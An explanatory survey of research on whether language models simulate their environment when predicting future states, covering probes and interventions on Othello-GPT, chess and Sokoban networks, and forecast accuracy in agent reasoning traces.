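# Do language models simulate their environment when they predict future states in their reasoning?

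## What would it mean for a language model to simulate an environment?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now use such models as agents. The model receives a description of a game board, web page or computer terminal and responds with an action, which another program carries out. Before responding, the model usually generates a reasoning trace, in which it often describes what the board or screen will look like after the action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a study of agents that learned to predict how their environments respond, calls this "mental simulation".

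In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could test alternatives there before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. It is hard to tell from a language model's text alone whether it does anything similar. A sentence such as "the box will now be next to the target" may come from working out what a move does, or the model may have already settled on the move and be describing its intended result.

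### States, actions and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning and control theory. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. The transition function is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it, in slightly fuller form, as

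$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The tilde means that the next state comes from a probability distribution, since on slippery ice the same step may end in different places. In a deterministic game the distribution puts all its weight on one outcome. Many agents see only part of the state (a web page does not display the server's database) and have to infer the rest from what they have observed so far.

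A policy is the rule that chooses actions, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$, where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions and $g$ is the task. Here the policy is the language model. A rollout is a sequence of actions and states, whether the agent executes it or only imagines it. A measurement is on-policy if it uses the states and actions that the policy itself produces.

Two kinds of training shape these policies. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example texts, such as transcripts of solved puzzles. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Researchers score models with Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The two scores can differ widely. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu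 and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With no training on their version of the game, the model had a Pass@1 of 16.3% and a Pass@8 of 47.3%.

A world model is anything that predicts how an environment changes. It can be a separate simulator, such as a second program or network that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a predicted next state. A planner can query it about any move, including bad ones. A world model can also be implicit, meaning that knowledge of states and transitions exists inside a model that was not built as a separate simulator. Zhu explains how ordinary language-model training could produce an implicit world model. If a text records an observation, an action, and the next observation, a model that learns to predict the tokens of that last observation is learning the transition. Zhu adds that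 predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long stretches.

Unlike a separate simulator, a reasoning trace has no input for the action. The same model generates the plan, the forecast and the move. Chen and colleagues, who train models to write next states, call their method "policy-centric" because the forecasts depend on the plans the policy tends to produce.

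### A Sokoban example

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull it or push it through a wall. Chen and colleagues include a sample output in their prompts to show models the format they want. The sample below is lightly reworded, with plain labels in place of the markup. Coordinates are (row, column), counted from zero at the top left. P is the player, X the box, O the target and # a wall.

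```
CURRENT STATE
######
#__###
#_P###
#_X#_#
#__O_#
######
Player (2,2), box (3,2), target (4,3)

PLAN
Down: the box goes to (4,2).
Left: I move to (3,1).
Down: I am beside the box and can push it Right next.

PREDICTED STATE
######
#__###
#__###
#__#_#
#PXO_#
######

ACTION
Down, Left, Down
```

The predicted board shows the position after all three moves. One more move, Right, finishes the puzzle on the next turn:

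| Move | Player | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| Down | (3,2) | (4,2) |
| Left | (3,1) | (4,2) |
| Down | (4,1) | (4,2) |
| Right | (4,2) | (4,3), on the target |

Looking ahead helps in this game because some pushes are irreversible. The first move, Down, pushes the box into the bottom row, where it must stay because the player would have to stand inside the wall below to push it back up. This does no harm here because the target is in row 4, but the same move would make the puzzle unsolvable if the target were any higher.

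The sample contains both state estimation, which is writing down the current state, and next-state prediction, which is writing down what the state will be after an action. *VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that see their environment as images, calls these StateEstimation and TransitionModeling. Next-state conditioning means that a model has to write the predicted state before its final action, so that it generates the action with the prediction in its context. The sample has this form, but its plan names all three moves before the predicted board appears.

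### Activations and written text

If a model knows the general rules of Sokoban, that knowledge is in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Any knowledge of this particular board has to be somewhere else. It could be in the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes each token, or in the written trace. Nobody can read activations directly, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover facts from them, such as what a square contains. Anyone can check the written trace against the real board.

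Activations and written reasoning also differ in the computation they allow. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use results from complexity theory to argue that a single pass through the network cannot, in general, carry out a procedure whose number of steps grows with the problem. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit because each written state becomes input for the next step. A model might therefore work out a few Sokoban moves in its activations but need to write down intermediate states to work out forty.

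Training methods differ in a similar way. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that make their predictions in text, describes two groups of methods. The first teaches a policy to predict states early in training and then leaves that knowledge in the weights. This keeps the output short, but the policy no longer simulates when it acts. The second has the policy write out its predictions each time it chooses an action, which requires more text and more complicated training.

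### Four properties of a simulation

Zhu describes simulation as building a model of a system and experimenting with it, to understand the system or to compare strategies. A policy that writes its own predictions simulates its environment in this sense when those predictions are accurate, depend on the action, influence which action it chooses, and can be chained over many steps.

The closest published parallel is the distinction in *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) between a "Predictor", which is good for one step, and a "Simulator". A Simulator must stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly when someone changes the action, and respect the laws of its domain (no box passes through a wall). The paper points out that none of these conditions implies the others, and the same is true of the four properties here.

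**Accuracy.** The predicted state should match the state that the environment then produces, and its accuracy should be compared with that of copying the current state. In the example, only four of the 36 squares change over three moves, so a model that copied the current board would get 89% of the squares right. A forecast that does no better than copying is evidence against simulation, even if its accuracy is high.

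High accuracy is also weaker evidence of simulation than it looks. Quanta Magazine reports on a language model that learned to give nearly perfect directions in Manhattan. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance fell sharply, which suggests that it had learned a collection of local rules rather than a street map.

**Dependence on the action.** If the opening move in the example were Left, the correct forecast would put the player at (2,1) and leave the box at (3,2). A model that still predicted the box at (4,2) would be describing what usually happens next, whatever the agent does. The probability of an action and the observation that follows it can be split in two ways, as Zhu shows:

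$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$
$$\phantom{p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g)} = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)\; p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation. In the first line, the agent chooses an action and then predicts its consequence. In the second, it predicts a future and then finds an action that leads there, so the prediction can't depend on the action. Both can produce the same actions and the same correct predictions, so we can't distinguish them by measuring accuracy on the actions a model actually takes. We would have to test its predictions for actions it would not have taken.

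*AnyGoal* (2026) runs a test of this kind on world models trained on recordings of an expert. It holds the state fixed, replaces the recorded action with others, and measures how much the model's internal prediction changes. The paper warns that low sensitivity is not always an error. For instance, when the player is at (4,1), Left and Down both run into a wall, so the correct prediction for each is an unchanged board.

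**Influence on the choice.** A forecast could be accurate and specific to the action without affecting what the model chooses. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing any reasoning trace by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the output changes. In Sokoban, one could edit the prediction so that the planned pushes leave the box stuck in the corner at (4,1). If the model still makes those pushes in repeated trials, the forecast was not guiding it. A model's activations can also contain knowledge that its actions don't reflect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 3,194 decisions by the open model gpt-oss-20b in a grid world, to separate bad moves made because the model misjudged the state from bad moves made even though it judged the state correctly.

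Chu and colleagues would not make influence part of the definition. They treat use in planning as a separate matter, since a weather emulator can be a good simulator even if no planner uses it. This seems right for a standalone program. But when a policy writes forecasts while reaching a decision, we can also ask whether it simulates in order to decide, and the forecasts' influence on the decision bears on that question.

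The model should be able to **chain** its predictions, which requires each predicted state to be accurate enough to serve as the starting point for the next. In the example, the model should be able to take the imagined board with the player at (4,1) and correctly predict what Right will do, without first seeing the real board. Predictions that are right for one move but wrong after several are evidence against this property. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, ten steps in a row will be right only about 35% of the time. In practice, one misplaced box can make every later board wrong, even if the model applies the rules perfectly from then on.

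### Weak and strong senses of "world model"

Much of the disagreement about whether language models have world models comes from the term, which many researchers use for something weaker than simulation. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* notes that it has no agreed definition and describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using models of the solar system as examples. The weakest is a lookup table of memorised answers. A map shows where things are. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, also shows how they move, but it cannot show what would happen if the Sun were heavier, as a simulator can. In Sokoban, a map gives the position of the box, an orrery plays the usual solution forward, and a simulator works out the result of any move the player might try.

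Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define the term at about the level of the map. They require a network to represent the current state and explicitly do not require it to simulate the results of actions. Formally, let $\alpha$ turn a world $w$ into the network's input, let $f_1$ be the network's computation up to some layer, and let $\varphi$ pick out the aspect of the world in question, such as the box's square. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$, typically a linear probe, recovers that aspect from the activations:

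$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

The definition concerns what happens inside the model, so perfect behaviour alone does not satisfy it. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but the authors think it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

They add the condition that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could recover the same fact directly from the input. The Sokoban prompt states the box's current coordinates, so finding (3,2) in the activations would be little evidence of a learned world model. The prompt doesn't state where the box will be after a move the model has not yet made. A probe that recovered that position would have found something the network computed, but it wouldn't show whether the model could do the same for other moves or whether it used the result.

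## Do models track present and future states without writing them down?

To choose a legal fortieth move in a board game, a language model needs some record of where the pieces are. If it hasn't written the board down, that record has to be in its activations. Researchers have looked for this record, mostly in small networks trained on a single game, and have good evidence that some of these networks compute the current state and use it. The evidence that networks compute future states is weaker, and the clearest evidence comes from game-playing networks that work differently from language models.

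### Probes and interventions

To build a probe, researchers run a network on many games and save its activations at one layer after each move. They pair these with a fact they already know, such as whether a certain square is black, white or empty. They then train a classifier to predict the fact from the activations and test it on games it has not seen. The simplest kind of probe is linear:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

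Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights with one row for each possible answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a layer between the activations and the scores, so it can also find information that the activations don't encode linearly.

A more powerful probe might compute more of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Even if the activations only preserve the list of moves, a strong enough probe could learn to work out the board from that list. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy's activations still carry some information about the moves, but the copy has learned nothing about the game, so the difference in accuracy between the two probes shows what training added.

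An accurate probe only shows that the information is present, and the network might never use it. An intervention gives stronger evidence than decoding alone because it tests whether the information affects the output. It changes the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, then lets the network finish its computation. If the output now fits the altered board, the edited activations affected it.

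### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some computation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer GPT model only on lists of Othello moves. The model learned to predict the next token from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square that a player can fill. Nothing in the tokens indicated which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move out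 of the four possible. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes on this model got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, while the same kind of probe on a random network got 26.2% wrong.

The researchers then adjusted the model's activations little by little until the probe classified a disc as the other colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.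 The model could not have memorised the right moves for those boards from legal games.

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Editing also became simpler, because adding one vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's colour, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. This network therefore has a learned world model by the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed.

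Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which combines the rates of false alarms and misses) of about 97%. The flipped discs are the difference between the previous board and the current one, so this is the closest the Othello work comes to finding a transition function. But the model cannot be replaying the game move by move, since it has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves. The result also concerns a move that has already happened, so it doesn't show that the model predicts future boards.

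The model also seems to use more than its internal board to pick legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once most squares are full. Editing the board still changed the model's predictions late in the game, so the model probably uses several methods at once.

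Othello-GPT was tiny, so it was unclear whether ordinary language models would learn the same thing. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Models that had already learned English had no consistent advantage and often learned the game more slowly. All of them did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%.

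Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, rather than probing individual squares or editing activations. The mapped activations had cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.97 with the other model's, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models learn to represent the board, but that claim is hard to accept.

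Two models could resemble each other because both represent the board, or because both represent something simpler, such as which squares the players have filled. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage they still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on the random games. The replication does show that larger language models can learn to play legally from move lists alone, but the evidence that a model uses an internal board still comes mainly from the original small network.

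Agents often can't see the full state, and neither can poker players. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on more than two million simulated hands. A nonlinear probe identified the type of hand a player held with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe with about 80%. Another probe's estimates of the player's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulation. The researchers made no interventions on the model. Both signals were also strongest in the earliest layers, close to the cards in the input, so the probes may have computed much of this information from the cards instead of reading it from the model.

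### Are the learned rules sound?

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without knowing the state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the chosen column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of states.

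Their alternative is to test whole sequences of moves. It rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, which implies that for any two different states there is some sequence of moves that is legal from one and not from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking one move at a time can miss the difference. The theorem suggests two tests:

- **Compression:** if two histories lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the Sokoban example, Left and Up-Left-Down both put the player at (2,1) and leave the box where it was, so whatever is possible after one is possible after the other.
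- **Distinction:** if two histories lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are legal in only one of them after that history, and reject them after the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on championship games, and to models that they trained on routes through Manhattan. These include the navigation model whose directions failed after small detours. In the table, 1 is a perfect score. The last column gives the share of games or routes that remained valid when each of the model's moves had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

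| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The model trained on random Othello games passes, which supports the results from the probes and edits. The shortest-paths model fails, even though a linear probe could recover its current intersection 91% of the time. So even when a probe can decode the current state from a model, the model may not apply the right rules to that state.

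The compression test is strict. It counts a continuation as accepted only if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%, and the model fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is a mismatch. The championship model, which was trained on expert games, probably gives many legal but poor moves a probability close to that threshold, so its score of 0.00 may exaggerate the problem. But the model also does badly on the detour test, which has no such threshold.

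Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use a stricter standard. They call a model sound if its top choice is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal top choice shows that a model is unsound. They trained 24 chess models on lists of moves, using six sets of games and four training objectives. An adversary then played White against each model, always choosing the legal move that maximised the probability of an illegal reply.

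None of the models was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. But the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against a model trained on 10 million random games with standard next-token prediction. A model trained on 16 million human games failed in just under 40% of games, but this rose to 86% when play began after 60 random moves. The increase suggests that this model was relying on familiar positions. Soundness is a demanding standard, though, and a model can fail it while knowing most of the rules.

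Balogh and Jelasity also asked whether the board that a probe finds has anything to do with the move the model predicts. They report three reasons to think the link is weak:

- Another adversary chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. If the models relied on that board, this should have been an effective way to cause illegal moves. It was sometimes less effective than an opponent that simply played the model's own favourite legal moves.
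- The change in the final activations that would most improve the predicted move was almost at right angles to the change that would most improve the probe's board. This was true even of models trained to predict the board and the move together.
- In the models trained on large datasets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves that this adversary provoked were legal on the board the probe reported. Most of the time, then, the board in the activations already ruled the move out, and the model chose it anyway.

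This does not necessarily contradict the Othello results, because the experiments measured different things. The Othello experiments edited activations, starting in the middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move, and did not edit activations. A chess model might use the board in earlier layers and rely on it little by the last. Their results do show that a correct board in the activations is not enough to ensure a legal move.

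Researchers can test state tracking without a probe by having the model write out the board. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the moves of real chess games and had it write the resulting position. After five moves, a random four-move continuation from the written board was also legal on the real board about 60% of the time. After 50 moves, the length of the longest games, this fell to about 1.5%. The researchers note that a wrong board does not prove that the model failed to track the state, because the error may come from the writing.

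### Fine-tuned planners

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) studied Gemma 2 9B, an open general-purpose language model from Google, after fine-tuning it to plan in two simple domains. In Blocksworld, the model has to build a given stack by moving one block at a time. In Logistics, it has to deliver packages by plane. The training examples contained a starting state, a goal and a list of valid actions, with no states in between.

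The researchers compared models trained on plans from three sources: a conventional planning program that finds efficient solutions ("optimal" plans), random walks, and random walks that never return to an earlier state. On average, the models solved 99.2% of new problems of the same size. To see what else the models had learned, the researchers stopped each generated plan at a random step and appended every possible next action, valid or invalid, one at a time.

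Linear probes on the appended actions separated valid from invalid ones with F1 scores near 1.0 from the middle layers onwards. Probes for the state that would follow the action had uneven results. In Blocksworld, they could predict whether the arm would be empty but were poor at predicting which block would be on top of which, the fact a stacking plan depends on most. Judging an action valid may take only a few facts about the state, so the high validity scores don't show that the model had predicted the whole next state.

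The models' output probabilities, however, were higher for every valid action than for every invalid one in about 81% of test plans after training on random walks, 29% after walks without repeated states, and 9% after optimal plans. The model trained on optimal plans probably still represented the other valid actions, since the probes could identify them. Training only on efficient plans doesn't teach a model to give other valid actions much probability. Developers often fine-tune agents on successful transcripts, so an agent's internal states could also contain more information about the actions it didn't take than its output suggests.

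However, good internal representations did not make the plans reliable on larger problems. The Blocksworld models had trained on problems with three to five blocks, and Emami and colleagues also tested them on six to ten. The model trained on plain random walks reached none of the goals, and the one trained on optimal plans reached 59% with six blocks and 6% with ten. The validity probes remained accurate throughout. The researchers did not edit the activations, so it is unclear whether the plans depended on the information that the probes found. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* looks for a similar mismatch in a grid world.

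### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

All of these probes recover either the present state or the result of an action already in the text. To look ahead, a network has to represent something about moves that nobody has made or named yet.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, internally represents future board states. Leela normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. The researchers studied the network alone, which takes in a board and gives a probability for each legal move in a single pass. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve those.

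In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should have information about the rook's later move. To test for this, the researchers used activation patching:

1. They made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network.
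2. They ran the network on the changed board and saved its activations.
3. They ran it again on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square with the saved ones.
4. They measured how much the probability of the correct move fell.

Patching the square where the later move would land (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. At the tenth layer, it cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Apart from the first move's destination and the square that the researchers had changed, no other square had as much as a third of that effect on the log odds.

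The researchers also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, which often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting just one of its attention weights to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

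This is causal evidence of look-ahead, but only in positions that the researchers picked because those positions seemed to require it. The puzzles also contain many sacrifices like the one on g6, and the effects were weaker in other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about boards up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences the network learned in training can override look-ahead when it chooses a move.

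A network that plays Sokoban seems to plan much further ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance and causally affects them. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level, when the network sometimes walks in circles. This gives it more time to compute before it has to push a box. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes groups of activations that form part of the mechanism. They represent the tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or much later. The paper also reports that showing the network the first board ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

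These experiments mostly recover future moves rather than future boards. In Sokoban, the current board and a list of moves determine every later board, but a network could store the moves without storing the later boards.

These networks also differ greatly from language models. Leela receives the whole board at once, and information can flow in both directions between any two squares, while a language model processes tokens in order and may have to reconstruct the board from text. The Sokoban network is recurrent: it carries its activations over from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a plan as it moves. A language model gets extra computation mainly by writing more tokens. Training also strongly favored looking ahead in both game networks. The Sokoban network learned by reinforcement learning on that one game, and this version of Leela learned from games in which an earlier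 version had used explicit search. The chess and Sokoban results show that neural networks can learn to look ahead internally, but they don't show that language models do.

### How far ahead do language models look?

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested language models more directly. They trained probes on the activations at each point in a reasoning trace to predict the next few tokens, the length of the whole trace, and the final answer. They used 12 tasks and two models, the open model Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

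In one task, Parity, the models have to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. They go through the list and keep count in writing. The table shows the probability the probe gave the correct answer at different points in the smaller model's trace. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Point in the trace | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Three digits still to count | 0.49 |
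| Two digits still to count | 0.51 |
| One digit still to count | 0.51 |
| Just after the last digit | 0.97 |

With one digit left, the model needed only one more step to compute the answer, but the probe still did no better than chance. The same was true of Qwen3-32B. The probe may have missed information encoded in another form, but it could reliably read the answer one step later.

On general knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the same model gave when it had to respond without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough first impression and not the result of a plan. The probes could also predict the length of the trace on Parity, but there the length depends on the number of digits in the question. They did much worse on a task where the question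 contained no such clue.

These results fit the argument from complexity theory that models need to write down the intermediate steps of long computations. The results come from question answering, though, and nobody in this study asked a model to choose an action and then checked its activations for the resulting state.

A model may look ahead even when its reasoning trace contains no forecasts. Leela and the Sokoban network look ahead without producing any text, and a language model might work out the effect of a move or two in the same way. Counting the forecasts in a trace may therefore underestimate how often the model predicts states.

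## How often do reasoning traces forecast states, and how accurately?

If an agent writes that a command will fail and then runs it, the output shows whether the forecast was right. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) reports such a check on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a Linux terminal.

The researchers selected the turns in which an agent explicitly predicted the environment's next state in its reasoning, then compared each prediction with what the terminal returned after the agent acted. A prediction counted as correct if it was "semantically consistent" with the terminal's output, even if the wording differed. Accuracy was 69.9% before the model was trained on next-state prediction and 78.3% afterwards.

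### Training a model to predict its environment

The researchers took a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that had already gone through general fine-tuning and trained it with RL on a task that involves no decisions. The model reads the record of an agent's session, up to and including the agent's latest action, and writes what the environment returns next, such as the output of a command, a page of search results or a text description of a phone screen. The data for this stage comes from about 92,000 recorded sessions in seven kinds of environment.

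Most of the reward comes from a second language model, which compares the prediction with the real output and grades it on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples a program can check the prediction directly, and this check makes up a tenth of the reward.

Predicting an output can take several steps. In one example from the paper, a command tries to fetch a page from a local web server and pass it to a program that formats data. The model has to account for the fact that Node.js is missing, so the server never started and nothing is listening on the port. The fetch fails silently, and the formatting program receives empty input and stops with a specific error message.

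After this training, the researchers tested the model as an agent, with no further fine-tuning. It improved on all seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
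| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The last three benchmarks cover kinds of task that were absent from the prediction training, so the model probably did not just memorise how a few environments behave.

Forecast accuracy and the agent's performance both rose after the same training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* treats the rise in accuracy as direct evidence that the agent improved because it learned to predict before acting, but the data don't establish this. The training also exercises other skills that an agent needs, such as reading a long session and recalling how software works, and these may have contributed to the improvement. The paper lists several of these skills as requirements for good prediction.

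Its main example does show how a forecast could help. The agent has to set up Postfix, a mail server, so that messages to a mailing list reach a program called Mailman. Both versions of the model configured the routing table, and in both cases Postfix rejected the list's address as an unknown user.

The untrained version predicted that Postfix checks the recipient only after it has chosen a route, so the routing table would be enough. It kept trying other routing settings until it ran out of time. The trained version predicted that Postfix would reject the address before consulting the routing table. It added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients instead, and the setup passed every test.

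But both versions had already seen the rejection when they wrote these predictions, so the correct one is as much a diagnosis as a forecast. It also concerns changing the routing table alone, which the model decided not to do. When a forecast leads a model to drop an action, there is usually no output to check the forecast against, so the accuracy figure may leave out some of the most useful forecasts.

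### How common are forecasts?

The 78.3% covers only turns that contain a prediction, and the paper's main text does not give the share of turns that do. The model would correctly predict what happens in 39% of all its turns if half of them contain a prediction, but in only 8% if a tenth do.

The missing share also makes the increase harder to interpret. A model can improve its accuracy by learning more about terminals, or by making predictions only when the outcome is obvious. The two versions also worked through the tasks separately, so they predicted the results of different commands in different situations.

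In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families play simple video games without being told the rules. In one run of 210 steps, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote long traces at the start of each attempt and whenever something new happened. In between, it wrote short notes about carrying out the plan.

Some of those short notes still contain forecasts. In a game based on *Zelda*, the same model's first trace was 12,115 characters long, mostly spent working out which coloured object was the player. By step 17, the model was writing that it was at (12,4), its target was at (17,4), and moving right would take it to (13,4). This note predicts the player's next state but leaves out the game's enemies, which move at random.

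How common forecasts are therefore depends on what we count. Forecasts might appear in most turns of a run like this one if a single coordinate is enough, but there might be hardly any if a forecast has to describe the whole state. We would also have to separate forecasts from comparisons the model makes after a move, which describe a change without predicting one. For example, after its first move in the *Zelda* game, the model noted that the dark blue object had gone from (6,9) to (6,8) and concluded that this was the player.

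Botos and colleagues have released the traces, more than 100,000 of them, so other researchers could do this counting.

Chen and colleagues instead require the model to make a forecast on every turn, so it can't skip the difficult ones. On-policy accuracy was only 31.9%, rising to 46.6% with training, though their models were also much smaller.

### Keeping track of a chessboard in text

A model needs the current state to predict the next one. Chess is a good test of whether a model has the current state right, because a program can compute the exact position after any sequence of moves.

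*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on "blindfold" chess, in which the model receives the moves as a conversation between the two players but never receives the board. The table shows how often models chose a legal move in 1,000 test positions without a list of legal moves. The first four are reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer.

| Model | Legal moves with the board shown | Legal moves blindfold |
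|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |

The last two models did slightly better without the board. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that GPT-4.1 often took a shortcut by moving the piece it had moved last. The conversation includes that piece's position, so the model can often find a legal move for it while knowing little about the rest of the board. As in the Connect Four example from Vafa and colleagues, a legal move is weak evidence that a model knows the state.

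DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct the board by replaying the game in their traces, but this went wrong in long games. DeepSeek-R1's legal answers came after 72 turns of conversation on average, and its illegal ones after 112. For o3, the averages were 88 and 129. In one trace, Doubao got stuck in a loop while listing its knight's moves, sending the knight back and forth between f7 and h8 dozens of times.

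The researchers then asked these two models to write out the whole board for 100 of the blindfold positions. DeepSeek-R1 got 5% right and Doubao got 1%. Both could identify every piece they were asked about when they saw the board, so their difficulty is with replaying the game.

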